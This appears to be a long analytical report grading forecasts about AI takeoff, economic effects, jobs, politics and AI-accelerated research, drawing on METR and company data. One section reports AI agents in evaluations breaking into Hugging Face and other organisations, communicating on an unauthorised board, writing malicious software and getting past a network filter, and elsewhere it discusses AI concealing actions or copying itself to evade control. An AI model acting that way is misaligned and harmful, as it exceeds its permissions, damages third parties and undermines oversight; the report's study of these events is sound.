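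The revenue method extends the growth of AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, an idea the group had described in December 2025. Revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, so at that rate it would reach $100 trillion in about six years. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it is unclear how much revenue would mean that AI can do a particular job. Fast-growing industries have also always slowed down eventually.

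All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which surprised and somewhat encouraged Lifland and colleagues. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods rely on the same projections of effective compute.

The August version also corrected a shortcut in the takeoff part of the model by requiring companies to train a new AI before they can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Crox had noticed what looked like the same shortcut in Davidson's model, where the largest training run seemed to happen instantly and restart continually.

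## Judging predictions about the economy, politics and public life

A forecaster can correctly predict AI systems' test scores and AI companies' revenue but still be wrong about how AI will affect the rest of the world. People who expect an intelligence explosion have also made predictions about economic growth, jobs, propaganda, public alarm and AI systems that act without permission. Some of these predictions could be graded by the end of 2026, with mixed results.

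### Christiano's output test

In 2018 Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by the growth of the world economy. Under his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

An economy must grow about 9% a year to double in eight years, 19% to double in four, 41% to double in two and 100% to double in one. At 3% a year, which Christiano treated as normal, doubling takes about 23 years. "Slow" is therefore a relative term, and AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used the word only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and called those lasting months or years "moderate".

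The two periods must not overlap, because otherwise even a fast takeoff would usually count as slow. If output doubles during 2030, it has also at least doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, unless the economy shrank over the first three years.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds AI powerful enough to double the economy in a year, someone will build AI that can make it grow by, say, 50%, probably years earlier. He still gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 85%.

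Nobody can score the test yet, because neither doubling has happened. A complete four-year doubling of output would settle it in favour of slow takeoff, even before any one-year doubling, but fast takeoff can't be established until output doubles in a single year.

Under Christiano's test, each year of ordinary growth makes it harder to forecast both an early explosion and a slow takeoff. Suppose the first one-year doubling of output starts in January 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must already have doubled between January 2025 and January 2029. If it grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. By November 2026, Christiano himself reportedly thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If it did, the takeoff would hardly count as slow under his own test.

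### An economy that stays quiet until late

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this test at length online. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

One of his reasons was that institutions are slow. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because most of the delay comes after the design. He also thought that small differences in ability could produce large differences in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery humans have but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world.

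Christiano replied to the last point that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies try hard to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objected that this was a reason to doubt the comparison with chimpanzees, but not a reason to expect a smooth rise. Events since then have favoured Christiano on this narrower question. AI much less capable than the kind either man worried about has hundreds of millions of users and earns OpenAI and Anthropic more than $100 billion a year. But the world economy has stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky expected.

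Economic growth could also change little at first simply because AI is still a small part of the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Even if the AI part grows steadily, it barely affects the total until it is large. In the example below, AI starts at 0.2% of output and the rest grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Total growth if the AI part triples every year | Total growth if it quadruples every year |
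|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 34% |
| 5 | 28% | 96% |
| 6 | 61% | 193% |
| 7 | 111% | – |

With annual tripling, output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling in year 7, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. With annual quadrupling, output grows by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast. In this example, takeoff changes from slow to fast when growth exceeds about 3.2-fold a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, though nobody knows whether revenue can keep growing nearly that fast until AI makes up a third of the economy.

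In both columns, growth in the first year would be hard to distinguish from growth in an ordinary good year. Unremarkable economic figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a forecast of an explosion in 2027 or 2028. They don't support such a forecast either, because people who expect no explosion predicted the same figures. Kokotajlo has argued that growth is a poor measure of both timelines and takeoff, because people could lose the ability to change course before growth speeds up.

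### Growth and jobs

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo predicted that any effect of AI on GDP would be too small to detect in 2024. For 2026, he predicted that the stock market would be "going crazy" about AI products that, like the internet before them, had not made the world economy grow faster. Both forecasts have held up. Todd also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he reported in October 2026 that there had been none.

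The forecast was correct but not difficult, since it only required an existing trend to continue. In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo summarised it as "no GDP growth in 2026 due to AI", a stronger claim than the one he had published. Building data centres adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI makes anybody more productive. AI can therefore account for some of a year's growth even if world growth is no faster than before.

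Some company leaders have predicted much larger effects. According to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), Amodei predicts that US growth will rise from about 2% to 10–15% a year, and Musk expects AI to push it above 4% in 2027. The column, by a researcher with a group at Oxford, calls this an illusion because manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US economy. Doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%, while care work, construction and hospitality would change little.

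A one-off gain of 20% would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years to arrive, and about 9.5 points if it took two. The argument works against sustained growth of 10–15% if AI can't do much in the other 80% of the economy, but Amodei's forecast depends on AI being able to do so. Musk's forecast is easier to judge because it has a number and will be due in about a year.

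Kokotajlo thinks that many economists rule out growth above 10% because it has never happened. He points out that growth was once far slower than it is now, and that grass and rabbits multiply within weeks, so nothing in nature prevents an economy from growing much faster. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, a person would have been right to predict that they were not about to live through an industrial revolution. Although Kokotajlo's argument shows that very fast growth is possible, Collier's is a reason to want strong evidence before expecting it in a particular year.

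On jobs, Kokotajlo's 2021 story has some workers losing theirs to automation by 2026, but on a scale not very different from earlier technologies. *AI 2027* is more specific, with turmoil in the market for junior programmers by the end of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports US figures that fit both:

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, year to April 2026 | −0.2% |
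| All workers in the least exposed jobs, year to April 2026 | +0.1% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs | −3.8% a year |

The decline among young workers sped up from 2.8% in the first year to more than 4% annually after April 2024. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, likewise finds no "jobs apocalypse" in the national figures but some evidence of harm to young office workers. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. SIEPR tentatively attributes only part of this rise to AI. *AI 2027* was right about who would be hurt first, but it did not quantify the "turmoil" it predicted, and it deserves less credit if the harm had another cause.

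Most forecasts of mass unemployment are not due yet. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reports a warning from Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google, that such a collapse could happen "if left unchecked". If "by 2027" means before the year starts, the deadline has almost passed without a collapse. But Harris attached a condition and said only that a collapse could happen, so the lack of one would hardly prove him wrong.

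### Use of AI

People have adopted AI faster than most forecasters expected. Todd thinks his own forecast, that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, may still come true. The only forecast he thinks may have been too optimistic is his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

These results are compatible with the flat GDP figures. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $105 billion a year, about 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy. A forecaster could underestimate that amount by half without the error being visible in world output.

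### Propaganda and separate internets

Kokotajlo's forecasts about politics did much worse. He wrote that by 2024 AI-written posts would promote much of the political material Americans read online. Political campaigns would train models on opinion polls to find content that moved people towards a chosen view, and chatbots would learn to nudge users towards "better views". By 2026 the internet would be split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, with most people staying inside one of them. He imagined Mormons building a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and payment system.

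When Collier asked him about this in 2026, Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed". He had assumed that technology companies would keep moderating in favour of the left, that AI would make this more effective, and that conservatives would leave to build their own systems. Instead, Musk bought Twitter, other companies became more neutral or changed sides, and many left-wing users stayed on the site. Collier pointed out that some partisan networks exist, such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but Kokotajlo thought these hadn't needed help from the technology. Collier also thought companies had found it surprisingly hard to give a model partisan views, because models trained on similar texts end up with similar opinions.

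Kokotajlo was less sure that he had been wrong about the amount of propaganda. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thought the effect could be negligible or as large as he had feared. This uncertainty is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the forecast of four territories, because people would notice if American conservatives had moved to their own email and payment systems. Two of the four territories were also easy to predict, since China and Russia were already controlling what their citizens could see online in 2021.

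One reader told Kokotajlo that he had been right after all, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems now influence people in less visible ways. That may be true, but it is not what he predicted. A grader who accepted it would have to accept similar substitutions from every other forecaster.

A stranger forecast in the same chapter was more accurate. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to develop a consistent story about their own feelings and desires, because users would keep asking and would find flat denials boring. He now calls this partly right. Companies did begin with flat denials and some later moved away from them, but he thinks he overestimated the role of market pressure. Anthropic, for example, seems to have had principled reasons for the change.

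### Public alarm

Christiano expected that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, "crazy stuff" would already be happening and probably everyone would be "freaking out". Yudkowsky thought this was wishful thinking by people who imagined the rest of the world would finally react as they would. He drew a comparison with Covid, which alarmed governments but didn't make them hurry to build more vaccine factories.

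Polls up to the end of 2025 supported Yudkowsky, since far fewer Americans named technology as the country's most important problem than the AI Digest's respondents had expected. But a person can be quite worried about AI and still name the cost of living first, and these polls predate the more alarming events of 2026.

### Agents acting outside their permissions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models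 had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that one model had written a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Many people in the AI safety community had warned for years that AI systems would pursue goals in ways their developers had not approved. Fewer had described anything like these events beforehand, and the more detailed forecasts fit them only loosely:

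- **Kokotajlo in 2021** wrote that AI systems would attempt no clever deceptions in 2024. For 2025 he had researchers inventing situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, with confusing results that shocked nobody. Collier thought this had happened often in 2025. His chapter on 2026 has no agents breaking into companies.
- **Yudkowsky in 2021** sketched an AI that hides a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals computing power. He offered it as one possibility among many and gave no date.
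- ***AI 2027*** has a whistleblower reveal in October 2027 that an AI is working against its developer. The real break-ins came 15 months earlier, but the agents involved were much less capable and there is no sign of a long-term plan against OpenAI.

None of these predictions specified both what would happen and when, so none deserves full credit. The general warning deserves some credit, particularly for the agents' communication with each other, which nobody had asked for. It deserves less for the hacking, since the agents were being tested on hacking and went on to attack the wrong targets.

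Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal most but not all of its actions would not start anything, because it would not want to get caught. The behavior of OpenAI's agents counts against this, since they acted anyway and Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days. Yudkowsky could answer that the agents did not understand their situation well enough to wait, in which case more capable agents might be harder to catch.

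Yudkowsky also thought developers would most likely respond by welcoming an AI that had learned to avoid disapproved behaviour, and that they would back off and try to fix the problem only with "unrealistic amounts of dignity". In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing training and other work that lets its most capable models use tools, after another agent got past a network filter. This response was more cautious than the one he thought most likely. He also predicted that a developer who backed off would fail to align the AI and that somebody else would go ahead. Both predictions remain open.

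### The sceptics' case

In November 2026 the writer Richard Hanania separated two predictions that people often combine: that AI would improve very quickly, and that it would transform the world. He accepted that the first had been right, which made the lack of transformation more puzzling to him. He asked where the growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life were, and how much longer people would have to wait.

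In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that separates inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so they expect the full economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too.

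Narayanan and Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from their adoption, so AI passing another test early is little evidence against their account. The quiet economy of 2026 fits that account well, but 20 months of ordinary growth is weak evidence for it because they described a median outcome over decades and gave no probabilities. The break-ins count somewhat against their view that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, although people did find and stop the agents.

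The usual reply to Hanania is that most forecasters of an intelligence explosion never expected large economic effects by 2026. Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) gives a recent example from an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in almost every field around the end of 2027, but expects mass unemployment only much later, because firms need time to adopt AI and build robots.

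| Forecaster | When the forecast was made | Economic effects expected |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018 | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one; no dates |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | None in world GDP until a sudden end |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | No faster growth by 2026, though his unpublished draft had AI taking over in 2027 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Large effects over decades |
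| Musk | 2026 | US growth above 4% in 2027 |
| Lin | 2026 | Mass unemployment long after 2027 |

The reply is fair to Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, who had already said in 2021 that the economic effects would come late, and did not adopt that view only after growth failed to appear. It is a poor defence of anyone who predicted a boom by now. And if a forecaster expects nothing unusual in the economy until the last moment, other people can't use economic figures as a warning, or to find out before then that the forecast is wrong. The Argument, an online magazine, describes a chart of GDP per person that shows a boom, human extinction and the existing trend as three possible futures. It calls such a forecast almost comically unhelpful, but more honest than assuming, out of dislike for AI, that it can't matter.

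### Grading a sceptic by the same rules

Sceptics seldom publish lists that others can grade. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, did so because he thought *AI 2027* was far off and realised that he couldn't gloat at Christmas 2027 unless he had put his own predictions on record. He wrote down 22 for the end of 2027. Some can be given a provisional grade a year early:

| Lunt's prediction | Position at the end of 2026 |
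|---|---|
| AI has not taken many jobs outside a few fields | On course |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Doubtful after the July break-ins, but "scary" has no threshold |
| Safety teams do not bring back an older model | No clear failure |
| People widely agree that language models are reaching a plateau | On course to fail |
| AI produces no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Probably wrong, if mathematicians confirm the recent proofs |
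| AI can beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before | Partly achieved, on Cotra's evidence |
| The market for AI companions at least doubles | Open |

Like Kokotajlo in 2021, Lunt gave no probabilities and left several terms vague. About 16 of his 22 predictions are that something will not happen or will not change. Lunt considered these common sense, but anyone who believed *AI 2027* would have thought most of them bold. As with the forecasts Todd compared, failures show up sooner than successes when predictions are graded before the deadline, so Lunt's record may look worse now than it will at the end of 2027.

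The failures are few but important because they concern Lunt's main argument, that language models are good at "shallow" thinking, meaning recall and step-by-step processing, but terrible at the "deep" thinking that makes new connections. He attributed this to their design. GPT-3 passes information through 96 layers in one direction for each piece of text it produces, and cannot return to an earlier layer to correct a mistake. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but he compared it to having one's memory wiped every ten seconds and keeping only a single written word each time.

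On this account, success at the Mathematical Olympiad proved little, because models have been trained on millions of similar problems. Unsolved problems are a much better test, since there is no answer to memorise. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of them by October 2026, and admits that he too had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and new ideas. If those proofs hold up, either language models can do more deep thinking than Lunt believed or mathematics requires less of it. Lunt could still be right about jobs, robots and self-driving cars, but for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give rather than because the models stopped improving.

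Lunt described his predictions as guesses based on intuition. He expects AI to become a major problem eventually, and says that being right about 2027 would not change what people should do about safety.

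## Testing whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI would speed up AI research inside a few companies first, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way while the wider economy still looked normal. The evidence so far comes from a randomised trial, surveys of AI companies' staff, records of the work AI agents finish, and METR's investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026. The results range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because these sources measure different things.

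### From faster coding to faster progress

The same help from AI speeds up a single task a lot, a researcher's work as a whole less, and the growth of AI capabilities less still.

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. A day's work then takes 0.6 days for everything else plus 0.04 days for coding, so the uplift in their labour is 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56. They also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally:

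speed of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same number of chips, software improves √1.56 = 1.25 times as fast. If normal progress comes half from software and half from bigger training runs, as *AI 2027* assumes, capabilities grow only 1.13 times as fast.

| What AI speeds up | Uplift in labour | Speed of software progress | Growth of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
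| Coding, 2 times | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Coding, 10 times | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Coding, infinitely | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| All research work, 4 times | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All research work, 10 times | 10 | 3.16 | 2.08 |

In this example, even instant coding speeds up AI progress by only 15%. To speed it up much more, AI would also have to help with the rest of the job, such as deciding what to try and working out why an experiment failed.

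Cotra's formula is fairly favourable to AI because it lets extra labour make up for a shortage of chips. If instead a company already kept all its chips busy and each improvement took a fixed number of experiments, faster researchers would wait longer for their turn, and progress wouldn't speed up. In practice they could use the time to design experiments that need less computing power or to catch mistakes before a run, but nobody knows how much that would help.

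### METR's randomised trial

In early 2025, METR tested uplift on single tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed real jobs they needed to do on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for years, and METR randomly chose which jobs they could use AI for. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the results. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which is an uplift of about 0.84.

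Random assignment makes this strong evidence about these developers and tools, but it is weaker evidence about people who don't know a project well, and little evidence about later models. The developers' beliefs may matter more today. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing the work they still thought it had made them 20% faster, so they overestimated their uplift by at least 40%.

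METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the data. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took.

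The refusals probably make the measured uplift too low. Suppose half the developers have an uplift of 2 and refuse to take part, while the other half have an uplift of 1.1 and take part. The trial would measure an uplift of 1.1, although the average is 1.55. But the refusals don't prove that AI helps, since the developers in the first trial also liked the tools but were slower with them.

### Asking the staff

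Surveys are easier to run than trials and have produced much higher estimates. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of about 4x with Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in spring 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double the figure staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

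The meaning of such a number is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful, and would have adopted much shorter timelines if they were.

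METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR said that the sample was small, that the questions were coarse and badly framed, and that its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also called the October polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for an employee is not the same as a gain for the company.

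Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day as before. Its paper *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their best coding agents for three months? In *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, each person's labour is worth 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as much. In Cotra's formula, giving up 30% of the computing power implies an uplift of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43.

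Both figures are far below 12, though the two companies use different models and researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues. Even so, people who had to weigh AI against something else they valued implied a much smaller uplift than people who only had to name a number. With a labour uplift of 1.67, capabilities would grow only about 1.15 times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

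Uplift is hard to measure, so METR also looked at its result, the growth of capabilities. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined training compute, staffing, surveys and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) on 5 November.

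The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall judgment was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

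People can convert points on this index roughly into time horizons. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum user dprkay, puts Anthropic's recent trend at about 29 points a year. If the two indexes have the same scale, the time horizon of Anthropic's models went from doubling every four months to every two.

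The estimate depends on which models one includes and how one draws the lines:

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate in its report on the model Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's lines, with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 or 1.69 |
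| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| All of METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The 95% interval covers the statistical uncertainty within one method, but the estimate also depends on which method is used. At the low end of the range in the last row, there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

The drop to 1.4 is the most important of these results. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already found, without any help from AI. If AI is speeding up research everywhere, the best models across all companies should also be improving faster, and 1.4 may be a better measure of that. But the 1.4 figure could be too low, because METR worked from Anthropic's internal data and may not have had other companies' unreleased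 models.

dprkay's version separates a jump from a change in speed. Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's earlier models, perhaps because it belonged to a new and larger class of model. Allowing for a jump makes the later trend less steep, but the trend is still more than 1.6 times as steep as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may reflect an unusually large amount of training compute and prove temporary. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay wondered whether this statement covered the jump as well as the change in slope.

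METR acknowledged two further reasons why its main estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

### What Anthropic had said

In August, Anthropic was more cautious. It wrote in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had also become less confident in this judgment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

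METR saw a private version of the same risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

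Anthropic has also set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it meets if its capabilities grow twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November, it told investors in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read the published results as evidence that Anthropic had already met it.

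That reading is plausible but not certain. METR's best estimate is just below 2 on the index, and its baseline is the average pace over 19 months. If progress was faster than that average for a sustained part of any earlier period, the company would have further to go.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, and that researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant rather than handing whole projects over to it.

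Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed what METR described as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

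Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His argument is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if METR is right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment for the most important number in the assessment.

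The rest of the evidence on causes is mixed:

- **Hiring.** dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, and two of them mentioned hiring. One considered it the biggest factor and the other put it among the two biggest.
- **A hidden factor.** Another of the researchers favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except for the information that it isn't AI.
- **Spending.** Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI.
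- **Timing.** Better tools take time to affect finished models, because researchers must learn to use them and then train something. dprkay noted that a single steeper trend fits best if AI help began to matter with Claude Opus 4.5, which came before Mythos Preview.

METR's statement about compute is compatible with the economists' finding. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and "other inputs" can include staff, data and chips for experiments.

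Cotra instead asked how useful AI would have to be to double overall progress. Software would have to improve about three times as fast, because bigger training runs would still contribute the rest at their usual rate. In her formula this takes about nine times as much labour, and her range is roughly 4 to 9. She then raised her estimate to perhaps 10, because each new improvement takes more work once months of rapid progress have used up the easiest ones. She found it striking that Anthropic's staff had reported 12.

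This agreement only weakly supports either number. The result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with computing power. A threefold speed-up in software requires 4.8 times as much labour if labour's exponent in the formula is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 39 times as much if it is 0.3. The staff figure also comes from polls that METR itself hardly trusted.

If Redwood's author was right that a true fourfold uplift was very unlikely in spring, Cotra's calculation of a tenfold uplift in October would still imply an enormous change in about six months. If the change was smaller, either something besides AI caused much of the acceleration or research depends less on computing power than Cotra assumed.

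### Five months ahead of *AI 2027*

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and that AI-driven acceleration was therefore five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

The 1.7 follows from METR's two main numbers. If capabilities grow 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the earlier pace. Eighty per cent of that is 0.72, so AI on its own would bring the pace to 1.72 times what it was.

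This isn't directly comparable to the speeds in the scenario, which apply to algorithmic progress alone. In *AI 2027*, AI makes that progress 1.5 times as fast in 2026, 3 times as fast in January 2027 and 4 times as fast in March. Since algorithms account for half of normal progress in the scenario, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress makes capabilities grow only twice as fast. Algorithmic progress at 1.9 times its normal speed would mean an overall pace of only 1.45 times normal, well below 1.7.

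| Acceleration at Anthropic | Pace due to AI, if it causes 80% of the extra speed | Equivalent speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.0 |

The scenario passes a speed of 2.4 before January 2027, so this conversion puts Anthropic less than three months ahead of the scenario in October 2026, not five. With the estimate of 1.4, Anthropic would be roughly where the scenario was earlier in 2026.

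The lead could be longer if research has become harder. The scenario compares a company that uses AI with the same company without it, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If the easy ideas are gone and Anthropic's algorithms would now improve at only 60% of their old pace without AI, then AI must be making that progress about four times as fast to bring it to 2.4 times the old pace. The scenario reaches a fourfold speedup in March 2027, five months after October. The claimed lead therefore depends on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, as well as on METR's two estimates.

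All of this is consistent with the pace multiplier of 70–90% that the AI Futures Project gave in August. That figure averages many predictions since April 2025, so AI's effect on research can be ahead of the scenario while other things are behind it.

### Nine minutes at Google

Naam makes the most detailed case that forecasters are overestimating present AI. He doesn't dispute the benchmark scores, but argues that they measure performance on tidy tasks with clear answers, while research inside a company is messy. He uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how often their agents finish real internal work to calculate an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

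Forecasts based on capability indexes imply horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. According to Naam's figures, the original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who may be new to a problem. Naam acknowledges that a company's own specialists could do the same work up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten to correct for this leaves factors of about 4 and 3. If time horizons double every four months, those factors amount to a delay of seven or eight months, compared with about 20 months without the correction.

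Naam replies that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If he is right, the gap will widen.

OpenAI's own summary, which compares March with October, looks very different. The table gives the success rates from that summary. The last two rows are a rough calculation from those rates, assuming that the odds of success change by a constant factor each time task length doubles.

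| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the usual trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks but were still unreliable on short ones. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, but they are close to Naam's.

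The relevant time horizon depends on how people use the agents. A researcher who can quickly recognise a bad result will gain from an agent that succeeds half the time, because a failure wastes little time. An agent that works unsupervised for weeks needs to be far more reliable. Naam's figures are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers than to METR's finding that it already helps them. METR attributed the speed-up mainly to AI assisting researchers.

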